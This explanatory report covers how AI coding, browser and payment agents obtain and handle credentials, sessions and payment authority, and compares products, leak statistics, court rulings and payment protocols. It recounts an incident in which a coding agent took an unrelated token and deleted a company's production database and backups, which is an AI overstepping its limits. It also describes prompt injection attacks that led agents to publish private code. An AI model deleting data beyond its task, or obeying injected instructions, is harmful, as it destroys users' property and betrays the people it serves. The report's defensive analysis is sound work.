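**Codex in the cloud** removes secrets after setup, before the agent starts work. But environment variables stay for the whole task, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, so the agent can read a database password saved as a variable rather than as a secret.

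The removal presumably doesn't cover copies, so if a setup script writes a secret to a file, the agent may find it there. Codex keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that container, so the copy could also reach colleagues' tasks.

Some tasks need a key while the agent is working, for example to test code against a live service. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer with this problem considered having the setup script load the secrets into the environment, then noted that saving them as ordinary variables would have the same effect and be simpler. A strict default can lead users to the less protected option, although one thread doesn't show how often this happens.

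**Copilot cloud agent** starts with a token that, according to GitHub, works only in the repository where the agent is running. An administrator can add "Agents secrets", such as a password for a private package store. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* explains that the agent receives these as environment variables, except those whose names begin with `COPILOT_MCP_`, which go only to MCP servers. GitHub hides the values from people who read the session logs, but the agent can still read the ones it receives.

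Until May 2026, administrators had to enter the agent's secrets in each repository. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced on 8 May that an organisation could share one secret across any or all of its repositories. Sharing saves a lot of copying, but it also means a hijacked agent in a minor repository could expose a key the whole company uses.

**Claude Code on the web** runs on Anthropic's servers and sends GitHub requests through a proxy. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the virtual machine holds only a limited credential, which the proxy checks and exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. The agent can push only to the session's current branch, and its GitHub API requests reach only repositories attached to the session, even if the user's token allows far more.

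The product had no secrets store for other services. Users could add environment variables, but anyone using the same environment could read them, so Anthropic advised against putting credentials there. If a user saved a GitHub token as a variable, it passed to the machine unchanged and the agent could read it, which defeated the purpose of the proxy.

| Product | Credentials available by default | Can the agent read credentials added later? |
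|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop | Most of what the user's account can read | Yes, unless the user has blocked or masked them |
| Codex cloud | No user secrets during the agent's work | Variables yes; secrets no, unless setup leaves a copy |
| Copilot cloud agent | A token for one repository | Yes, except those reserved for MCP servers |
| Claude Code on the web | The user's GitHub login, through a proxy | Yes, and so can other users of the environment |

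The three cloud products start with few credentials, and users add more as tasks require them. An agent on a laptop can reach nearly everything from the start, and the user has to take access away.

### Scope and lifetime

A credential's scope is what it allows and where, and its lifetime is how long it works. Suppose a developer with access to 40 repositories asks an agent to fix a bug in one of them. The agent could use the developer's personal token, which covers all 40 repositories and lasts a year, or a new token that covers only the one repository and lasts an hour.

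| What goes wrong | Personal token: 40 repositories, one year | Task token: one repository, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile bug report tells the agent to copy private code from another repository | The agent can reach the other 39 | GitHub refuses the request |
| A thief takes the newly issued token 30 minutes into the task | It works for almost a year, unless someone revokes it | It works for another 30 minutes |
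| Someone finds the token in an old log three weeks later | It works for about 11 more months | It has expired |
| The agent misunderstands the task and deletes a branch in the right repository | The deletion succeeds if the token allows it | The deletion succeeds if the token allows it |

Ganesan describes a real attack from 2025 in which a malicious issue in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The attack worked because one token covered every repository the user could reach.

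Giving a token a short lifetime does little against automated theft, since a malicious program can use the token within seconds of finding it. It helps more with forgotten copies in logs, backups and old configuration files. The program that issues short-lived tokens has lasting authority of its own, so it has to run where the agent can't reach it.

Neither limit prevents the mistaken deletion in the last row; the token also has to restrict which actions it allows. OpenAI's hosted agent service, for example, gives the program that runs an agent's tools a key that can only connect an environment to the service. Code written by the agent can read this key, but a thief who copied it couldn't use it for any other action in OpenAI's programming interface.

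### How many secrets are exposed

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to teach an agent a task. On 12 February 2026 the researchers recorded the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP, and randomly sampled 17,022 of them. They searched the sample for signs of credential handling, ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results.

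The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had roughly 5,200 such skills. The count could be too low, because the researchers looked closely only at skills that matched their keyword list. It is also a poor guide to how many people were affected, since a skill may have no users.

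Leftover debugging code accounted for 73.5% of the issues in the careless skills. Developers often print values to the screen while they look for a bug, and a line they forget to remove may print a key. In a normal program, only the person at the screen sees it. Agent software feeds the printed text back to the model, so the key enters the conversation, where a later question or prompt injection could expose it.

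Removing a key from the original skill often didn't end the exposure. Chen and colleagues found that keys deleted from 107 original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. To end the exposure, the owner has to cancel the key.

The largest counts come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and so benefits when the problem looks serious. It found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% on the year before. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) also puts the growth in public commits at 42.7%. By those figures, the number of new secrets per commit fell by about 6%, so the total rose because there was more code, not because the rate of leaking increased.

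GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, of which 2,117 still worked when it checked. It partly blames setup guides that tell users to paste keys into those files. It also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This doesn't show that Claude Code causes leaks, because people may use it more for new projects that connect to many services, which would contain more keys whoever wrote the code. GitGuardian also cautions against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to commit.

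Old keys also tend to keep working. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% were still valid in January 2026. A year-long token like the one in the comparison above would have expired by then.

Data from an attack give some idea of the credentials an agent can inherit. In late 2025 a new wave of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that steals developers' credentials, hit thousands of machines. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets. Many appeared in several places, so each machine held about 42 occurrences on average. The sample isn't representative of developers' laptops, because it includes only machines the attack reached and 59% of them were servers that build and test code. In another attack in 2025, on the Nx programming tools, malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. According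 to Ganesan, the malware started the AI command-line tools already installed there and used them to look for secrets.

None of these figures measures how much the exposed credentials could do. The closest evidence is an earlier analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which Ganesan cites. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens. This is only a rough guide to excessive access, because a fixed key may still have a narrow scope.

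### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 April 2026. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match.

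In his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the service. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. One request then deleted the live database and its recent backups in nine seconds.

The token was valid, and PocketOS had created it to add and remove web addresses. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token also had "blanket authority" over Railway's whole programming interface, including the command to delete volumes. He says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known.

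The agent's reasons for the deletion are less certain than the deletion itself. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some details come from the chatbot's own explanation, and a model's account of why it acted may be wrong. Crane also had an interest in blaming his two suppliers. The point about permissions holds whatever the agent's reasons were, because any program or person with that token could have sent the same request.

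At first, PocketOS had to rely on a three-month-old backup. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the data from off-site copies. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token*, a summary of coverage by The Register, reports that Railway patched its interface to prevent similar incidents, but doesn't describe the patch.

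A token limited to managing web addresses would have been the most direct protection, because Railway would have refused a deletion request from it. A token that expired after its original job might also have worked. Hiding the usual key folders might not have helped, because the token was in an unrelated file, which PocketOS could have blocked only if it had remembered that the token was there.

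### Should an agent have its own identity?

When an agent uses a person's login, the service usually attributes the agent's actions to that person. With Copilot cloud agent, GitHub instead lists Copilot as the author of its commits and the developer who requested the work as co-author. Claude Code on the web uses the developer's own GitHub credentials but adds a link to the agent's session in each commit and pull request. The user can turn this link off, so it is a weaker record than a separate author.

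Keeping agents under the user's identity has advantages. The company's existing limits apply automatically, so the agent can't open a file that the user can't open. When an employee leaves, closing their account also ends the agent's access. It is also clear who is responsible for the work. OpenAI requires employees to log in to Codex through ChatGPT and restricts that access to the company's workspace, where logs record what Codex did. Investigators can therefore review the agent's activity separately, even though the agent has no account of its own.

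Separate identities also create more accounts to manage. GitGuardian argues that companies adopting AI need to know which non-human accounts exist, who owns them and what they can access. It sells help with this, but the concern is reasonable because an abandoned agent account could keep its access for years. A separate identity can also weaken a requirement for a second reviewer, which is why GitHub has a rule against developers approving pull requests they asked Copilot to write.

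The opposing argument is that an agent should have its own identity because a user's account usually allows much more than any one task needs. The agent can then have fewer rights than the person it works for. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator can cut it off without locking out the developer, and investigators can tell its actions from the developer's.

Ganesan proposes a system that keeps a person responsible. Each agent would have a separate key for each service, linked to a named human's account. That person would sign a "mandate" that sets out which services and actions the key covers, when it expires, and which actions need fresh approval. A separate program would hold the keys in secure hardware, so the agent could ask to use a key but never copy it. An agent could pass authority to another agent, but never more than it had.

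Ganesan has not fully implemented the design, and it would offer weaker protection with services that don't support the standards it relies on. It would also still depend on people reading the approval requests for high-risk actions. People in Anthropic's tester study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason to doubt that safeguard.

Token exchange, an existing extension of OAuth, partly reconciles the two positions by letting a token record both the agent and the user it acts for. A company could use it to keep the user accountable while giving the agent narrower rights. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether those narrower rights are worth the work of defining them for every agent and service.

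At PocketOS, giving the agent its own account with few rights would not have been enough by itself, because the agent could still have found Railway's token in the file.

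## Browser and computer-use agents in the user's logged-in accounts

An agent in a browser where the user has already logged in doesn't need to find a token, as the agent at PocketOS did before it could delete anything. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as the user's own, even if an agent made it.

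### Why a browser session is broad access

Suppose a person has their email, their bank and their employer's travel system open and asks a browser agent to find a flight confirmation. The task requires reading one message, but the same email session would also let the agent send and delete messages and read password-reset codes from other websites. A token can be limited to one repository for one hour, whereas a browser session usually covers the whole account until the user logs out or the session expires. Until then, the agent can do anything the user can do without proving their identity again. A bank that asks for a fresh code before each transfer would still stop the agent from moving money.

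At work, one logged-in session can give an agent access to many systems. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*, a security review of the Comet browser, lists single sign-on sessions (one login for many company services) and administrator access to cloud services among the things an agent could use. OpenAI's *Computer Use* tells users to review an agent's actions on a website as if they were the users' own, because the site may treat them that way.

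### From a developer beta to everyday browsers

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a beta for developers. Claude received screenshots of a desktop and replied with instructions to move the pointer, click or type, and the developer's software carried them out. Anthropic advised developers to run it in a virtual machine and avoid giving it account logins.

OpenAI released a similar agent for consumers, Operator, in January 2025. It filled in forms and placed orders through a browser on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT Agent, which succeeded it that July, could also connect to services such as Gmail and GitHub, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Other products ran the agent in the user's own browser, where the user was already logged in to their accounts.

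| Product | First release | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | Merged into ChatGPT Agent; its website has closed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | July 2025 | Available, but browser control requires credits |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Withdrawn |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic), first called Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | Available |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Withdrawn on 9 August 2026 |
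| Codex Chrome extension (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Available |
| Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Available on most paid plans |

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Agent now lists the product as no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks. Michael and Roesner could still test ChatGPT Agent in May and June 2026, so OpenAI withdrew it after that. OpenAI also shut down its Atlas browser after ten months, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. OpenAI explained in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it was moving Atlas's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex.

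In September 2026, Perplexity began requiring what it calls Computer credits for Comet to control the browser, even for paying Pro subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). A subscriber with no credits presumably has an assistant that can discuss a web page but not act on it, so what Comet can do now depends partly on what the user has paid. Perplexity was still updating Comet in October 2026 (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*).

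### A hosted browser, where the user logs in for a task

The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work runs on a separate computer on OpenAI's side. It starts with none of the user's cookies, saved passwords or open tabs, and it keeps working after the user closes their laptop.

When it launched in July 2026 it could visit only public pages. If a site required a login or a payment, the task stopped, according to the July version of OpenAI's guide. OpenAI soon reversed this, as Notebookcheck pointed out. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how a login works:

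1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A second model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user inspects the address and a preview of the page, then types the username, password and any security code into a separate form.
4. Those details go straight to the remote browser. The model does not see the username or password, and OpenAI does not store them.
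5. ChatGPT resumes the task in the logged-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

The first four steps protect the password well, but the model doesn't need the password once the session is open. The fifth step matters more for access, because a user who logs in to a utility company, an accounting service and an airline between August and October may still have all three accounts open in the cloud browser in November. The hosted browser starts with no access to accounts, but without regular clearing it can end up with access similar to that of the user's own browser.

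When ChatGPT Agent needed to log in to a site, it paused and asked the user to take control of its virtual browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user typed. The browser's cookies persisted between sessions.

Websites can often recognise and block a remote browser. OpenAI tells users that a site may block the cloud browser even when the site works normally in their own. ChatGPT Agent made recognition easier by cryptographically signing its web requests, which let sites verify where they came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent in their index that did this.

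### An agent in the user's own browser or desktop

OpenAI's Codex Chrome extension works in the user's normal Chrome profile, with every session already open there. OpenAI recommends it for sites such as Gmail, Salesforce and a company's internal tools. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex for Chrome*, describes this as access to the user's full Chrome identity, including cookies, access tokens and the passwords that Chrome autofills.

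Chrome asks the user to let the Codex extension read and change data on all websites, read and change browsing history from all signed-in devices, manage downloads and communicate with other programs on the computer. OpenAI adds narrower permissions. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Codex asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. The "always allow browser content" setting, which OpenAI labels an elevated risk, removes these prompts. Codex must still ask each time it uses browsing history, which has no such setting.

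A site prompt is a fairly coarse control. If a user allows a mail site so that Codex can look up one message, Codex could also send a message from that site. Any further protection has to come from a separate confirmation of the action.

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a third arrangement, in which the browser runs on the user's machine but keeps its own cookies and logins, separate from Chrome's. Where a browser runs therefore doesn't determine which sessions it holds, and those sessions usually determine which accounts a hijacked agent could reach.

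A browser agent that runs locally can still send page contents off the user's machine. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). TechSpot's download page for Comet says that passwords and card details stay in secure storage on the device. The screenshots may still include other private information, such as a bank balance.

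Computer use extends the local design from the browser to other desktop programs. On a Mac, the user grants Codex permission to record the screen and control the pointer and keyboard, then approves each app before Codex can use it. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* reported that the feature had expanded to European users on Windows and macOS.

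This access partly bypasses the Codex sandbox. Shell commands and direct file edits stay inside the sandbox, but OpenAI warns that actions taken through a desktop app can change things outside the project folder. Codex cannot operate terminal apps or its own window this way, because controlling either could let it get around its security rules. It also cannot log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security prompts.

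An optional setting lets Codex use apps after the Mac has locked. Codex unlocks the machine briefly, covers every display while it works, and locks it again if anyone touches the keyboard or pointer.

### Four products compared

The table shows documented settings for one hosted browser and three agents in a local browser. The Claude column follows Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. The information on Comet's controls comes from a copy of Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant Permissions*, TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*, and reports of a November 2025 update.

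| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Codex Chrome extension | Claude in Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the agent works** | A browser on a remote computer | The user's Chrome | The user's Chrome | Perplexity's browser on the user's device |
| **Logged-in sessions** | Those the user opens there, which persist | All those in the Chrome profile | Those already open in Chrome | Those already open in Comet |
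| **What needs confirmation** | Each new site; payments, bookings and other commitments | Each new site; each use of browsing history | Each action, unless the user always allows the site; certain protected actions even then | Starting to act on pages; logins and purchases |
| **Blocked sites** | Any the user blocks; websites can also refuse it | Any on the user's blocklist | The user manages access site by site | Any the user blocks; administrators can also restrict sites |
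| **Local files** | None on the user's computer | Uploads, if the user turns on file access in Chrome | Downloads, after asking | No documented sandbox at the end of 2025 |

On a site the user has set to always allow, Claude can take several actions in a row without asking. It still asks before protected actions, which are downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information and granting authorisations. Anthropic recommends the always-allow setting only for sites the user completely trusts.

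### What confirmations and watch modes protect

A browser agent has to read pages written by strangers while it is logged in to the user's accounts. Prompt injection exploits this, and developers have not eliminated it. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents, and security researchers reported several in Comet during 2025.

If an attacker misleads the agent, a confirmation step lets the user stop the payment or message before it goes out. It cannot protect private information the agent has already read, so requiring approval before the agent visits a site is also useful.

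By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before visiting each new website. The user can switch to "Auto approve", in which ChatGPT assesses the address and asks only if it looks unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under all three settings, the browser still asks for confirmation of actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment.

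That second confirmation is probably less dependable than a sandbox, because an operating system can enforce a file boundary without having to interpret anything. OpenAI says ChatGPT is "designed to request confirmation", which suggests that the system first has to recognise an action as consequential. That is easy with a button marked "Pay now", but one marked "Continue" might either open the next page or complete the booking.

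Watch mode is more demanding because it required the user to supervise ChatGPT Agent on certain sites, where the user could see a mistake in the middle of a task as well as at the final step. OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser, its next product, lists no watch mode. According to the guide, users can leave the conversation and ChatGPT will pause when it needs them. OpenAI therefore replaced some continuous supervision with checkpoints. This is more convenient, and people may not watch closely for long anyway, but everything between checkpoints now depends on the model and its automatic safeguards.

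### ChatGPT Agent and Comet in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues used ChatGPT Agent and Comet as contrasting case studies. They rated ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4. They noted that it needed user approval for sensitive steps such as checkout and worked in a hosted virtual computer whose terminal had limited network access. They rated Comet L4 to L5, the highest range in the index, and wrote that it proceeded autonomously once started. They found no documented sandbox for Comet.

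OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Agent describes confirmations for high-impact actions, watch mode, and a list of blocked sites that applied to connected services as well as the browser. The agent was off by default in Enterprise workspaces. Their compliance logs included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, such as clicks.

The index entry describes ChatGPT Agent, which is no longer available. Its successor still asks the user before making payments and also asks before opening new websites, a check not listed in the entry. But it is meant to run longer without the user watching.

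The account of Comet needs more correction because Perplexity released an update that added approval steps in November 2025, before the index's cutoff date. According to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025), the update required Comet to get explicit approval before clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data from pages. The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards* describes narrower limits, with Comet pausing before logins and purchases but handling low-risk tasks alone.

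The two reports may describe different checkpoints. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* quotes a post in which Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, mentioned asking permission both to delegate a task to the assistant and to transact on the user's behalf. If these are separate checkpoints, Comet asks once before it starts to act on pages and again before a sensitive step, and works alone in between. That fits L4, where the user approves consequential steps, better than L5, where the user only observes.

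Perplexity also has an "Always Allow" option, which lets Comet act for the user without confirmation. Organisations can make it available to their members or turn it off. With the option on, L5 could still be accurate, at least for the steps it covers. The index's range of L4 to L5 is therefore still defensible, but its statement that Comet lacked approval gates was already out of date at the end of 2025. Its finding that Comet has no sandbox is harder to dispute. Perplexity has added ways to block the assistant on chosen sites and to turn off its web actions, but these permissions don't isolate the agent from the rest of the computer.

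In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser allege that the company kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched the collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, Comet's settings page did not accurately show what Perplexity collected.

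### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user can give an agent access to an account on a website whose owner doesn't want the agent there. The outcome of Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity depends on whether the user's permission is enough without Amazon's.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. A user-agent string is a label that tells a website which software is visiting. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

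Amazon argued that Perplexity was covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accused Comet of passing itself off as Google's Chrome browser. In Amazon's view, customers can share their own access but cannot authorise another company to enter Amazon's computers.

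Perplexity argued that people should be free to choose an AI to act for them. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". Both companies may be partly right, since Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out and a real interest in knowing whether a person or a program is using a customer's account.

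In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

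On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had considered how the law applies to such agents before. The court also held that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

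Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That ruling, the latest as of the end of November, leaves Comet free to shop on Amazon for its users for now, but it settles only the injunction, not the lawsuit.

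The ruling also may not protect every browser agent. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. One of those facts was that Comet's assistant worked through a browser on the user's own computer. A hosted agent sends its requests from the developer's machines, so a website owner would have a stronger argument that the developer is gaining access. A court might treat the two kinds of agent differently even if the user gave both the same permission.

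## Agents that can pay

An agent that shops in a logged-in browser, as Comet does on Amazon, can often pay with a card the user has saved on the site. During 2025 and 2026, card networks, AI developers and cryptocurrency companies built payment systems for agents. These systems differ mainly in when a person agrees to a payment and who can still refuse it.

### Four levels of payment ability

- Filling a basket: the agent chooses products and prepares the order, and the person pays at the shop's own checkout. Shopping in ChatGPT mostly worked this way after March 2026.
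- Paying after confirmation: the agent completes a purchase once the user has approved that particular one. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2026, works this way. So does Meta's Muse, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).
- Paying within a limit set in advance: the user agrees once to a set of rules, such as a maximum price, and the agent buys without asking again. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a mode for this.
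- Holding funds of its own: the agent's tools control a balance, usually in cryptocurrency, and can send money from it directly. One example is `base-mcp`, which connects agents to Coinbase's blockchain network, Base.

Circle's Agent Stack, launched in May 2026, lets agents hold and spend USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, within predefined limits, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex*.

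The levels also don't rank products by how much a user could lose. An agent with $20 in its wallet can lose at most $20, while a user who carelessly approves one purchase could put thousands of dollars on a card.

### One purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At launch it worked through dots, a recently released kind of OpenAI agent. If a user asks a dot to buy headphones, the purchase goes through these steps:

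1. **Setting up the card.** The user has already entered a card once, in a secure form and not in the chat. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* adds that the bank may ask for a one-time verification.
2. **Instruction.** The user asks for headphones. The agent finds a pair and prepares the shop's checkout page, so it sees the products and prices.
3. **Consent.** The user sees the shop, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
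4. **Token.** The card network issues a payment token, a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. **Payment.** The agent uses the token at the shop's ordinary checkout. Banks and card networks still assess the transaction and can decline it, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.
6. **Settlement.** The bank charges the user's real card, and the shop receives its money as it would for any other card sale. The user keeps the card's usual protection in eligible disputes, for instance over a defective item.

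As with a proxied key, the agent never receives the real card number, so it can't leak it. A hijacked agent could still put the wrong product in the basket, and the user would have to notice this at the consent step.

Business Today also says that users can set spending limits and authorise recurring purchases. These appear to be planned features, because OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. OpenAI expects that users will later be able to delegate purchases entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods.

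A card network can enforce the order of these steps, as Visa does on Visa Intelligent Commerce, its own platform for agents. Visa issues a token specific to the agent and authenticates the user's instruction with a passkey, a login key stored on the user's device. According to Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide for developers who connect to such platforms, the developer first creates an instruction with spending rules for one purchase. The agent receives card credentials only after the consumer approves that instruction with the passkey. After the purchase attempt, the agent reports whether it went through, according to Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide*. ChatGPT Wallet may not follow all of these steps, since it also works with two other networks.

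The consent record matters most when a payment is disputed. An ordinary card dispute involves the customer, the shop and their two banks. An agent adds its developer as a fifth party, according to Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура*. A record of what the user approved at least lets a bank tell an unwanted purchase from an unauthorised one.

### Consent in advance under AP2

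Google introduced AP2 in 2025 as a shared standard for recording consent. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what the user has agreed to. The current specification has one mandate for what the user is buying and a linked one for the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute.

When the user is present, the agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI controls. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, this screen shows the user the terms and collects the signature. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, then verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment credential, and the shop checks that the order matches the one it created. Without the separate screen, a hijacked agent could describe one basket to the user and get a signature for another.

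The user can also sign the terms of a purchase once, in advance, and the agent then completes it alone. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2* gives the example of a customer who wants a particular pair of trainers as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, provided they cost less than €250.

A price limit works well when the customer can name the exact product. It works less well when the agent has to choose, because the agent can still make a bad purchase below the limit. In November 2026 Visa published a benchmark in which 22 AI models each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times. The models had to find out what the customer needed through conversation and buy nothing if no product fitted. Visa judged 42.8% of the runs to be failures. The model still bought something in 54% of those failed runs, or about 23% of all runs.

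Some of those products may have suited the customer, since Visa also failed models that bought without learning enough. The benchmark doesn't yet cover checkout or payment. But it suggests that a confirmation step is useful for more than preventing fraud, at least if the user looks closely enough to notice that a television lacks a feature they need.

### A wallet that the agent controls

The UK AI Security Institute's study of agent tools, by Stein, includes a description of `base-mcp`. Its tools can check a balance, estimate the network's fee, send funds and run contracts on the blockchain. To set it up, the owner supplies a wallet's private key, the secret that authorises payments from that wallet. A payment then works like this:

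1. The agent checks the balance and the fee.
2. It calls the `send_transaction` tool to make the payment.
3. The software signs the transaction with the private key.
4. The network transfers the funds.

No bank assesses the payment, and the owner can't dispute it with a card company. The study's notes on `base-mcp` describe the sending tool as working "without external approval". The owner consents by funding the wallet and connecting it, and by accepting any approval prompt in the agent program.

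The description of `base-mcp` lists no spending limit, so an agent can in effect spend the wallet's whole balance. Products such as Circle's add a limit. A limit is reliable only if the wallet or its provider enforces it, because a prompt injection can override an instruction such as "spend no more than $50". Stein cites cryptocurrency thefts including one of about $47,000 and one of about $100,000.

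In 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software pay for digital services in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to ordinary money) without a person's involvement. In June 2026, Visa demonstrated a prototype that let an agent pay for digital services from a command line using card tokens (Visa, 2026).

### Instant Checkout and its replacement

OpenAI launched its first payment feature, Instant Checkout, in September 2025. It let Americans buy from US Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Stripe, which processed the payments, announced that over a million Shopify merchants would follow. OpenAI and Stripe published the underlying standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, at the same time.

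Few of those merchants joined. Shopify's president said about a dozen of its merchants were using AI shopping tools by March 2026, according to TechRound. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of shoppers who could use the buy button completed a purchase, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's statement to The Information that Instant Checkout was "transitioning to apps". Retailers would build their own apps within ChatGPT or take payment on their websites. At that point, only Instacart offered checkout inside such an app.

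OpenAI may not have withdrawn the feature completely. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, found that in June OpenAI's developer documentation still described it as available to approved partners.

Like Instant Checkout, ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval, but it lets the agent pay at many more shops. Instant Checkout worked only with merchants that had joined, whereas the Wallet's tokens work in existing card checkouts, so in principle the agent can use any shop that accepts the card and does not block agents.

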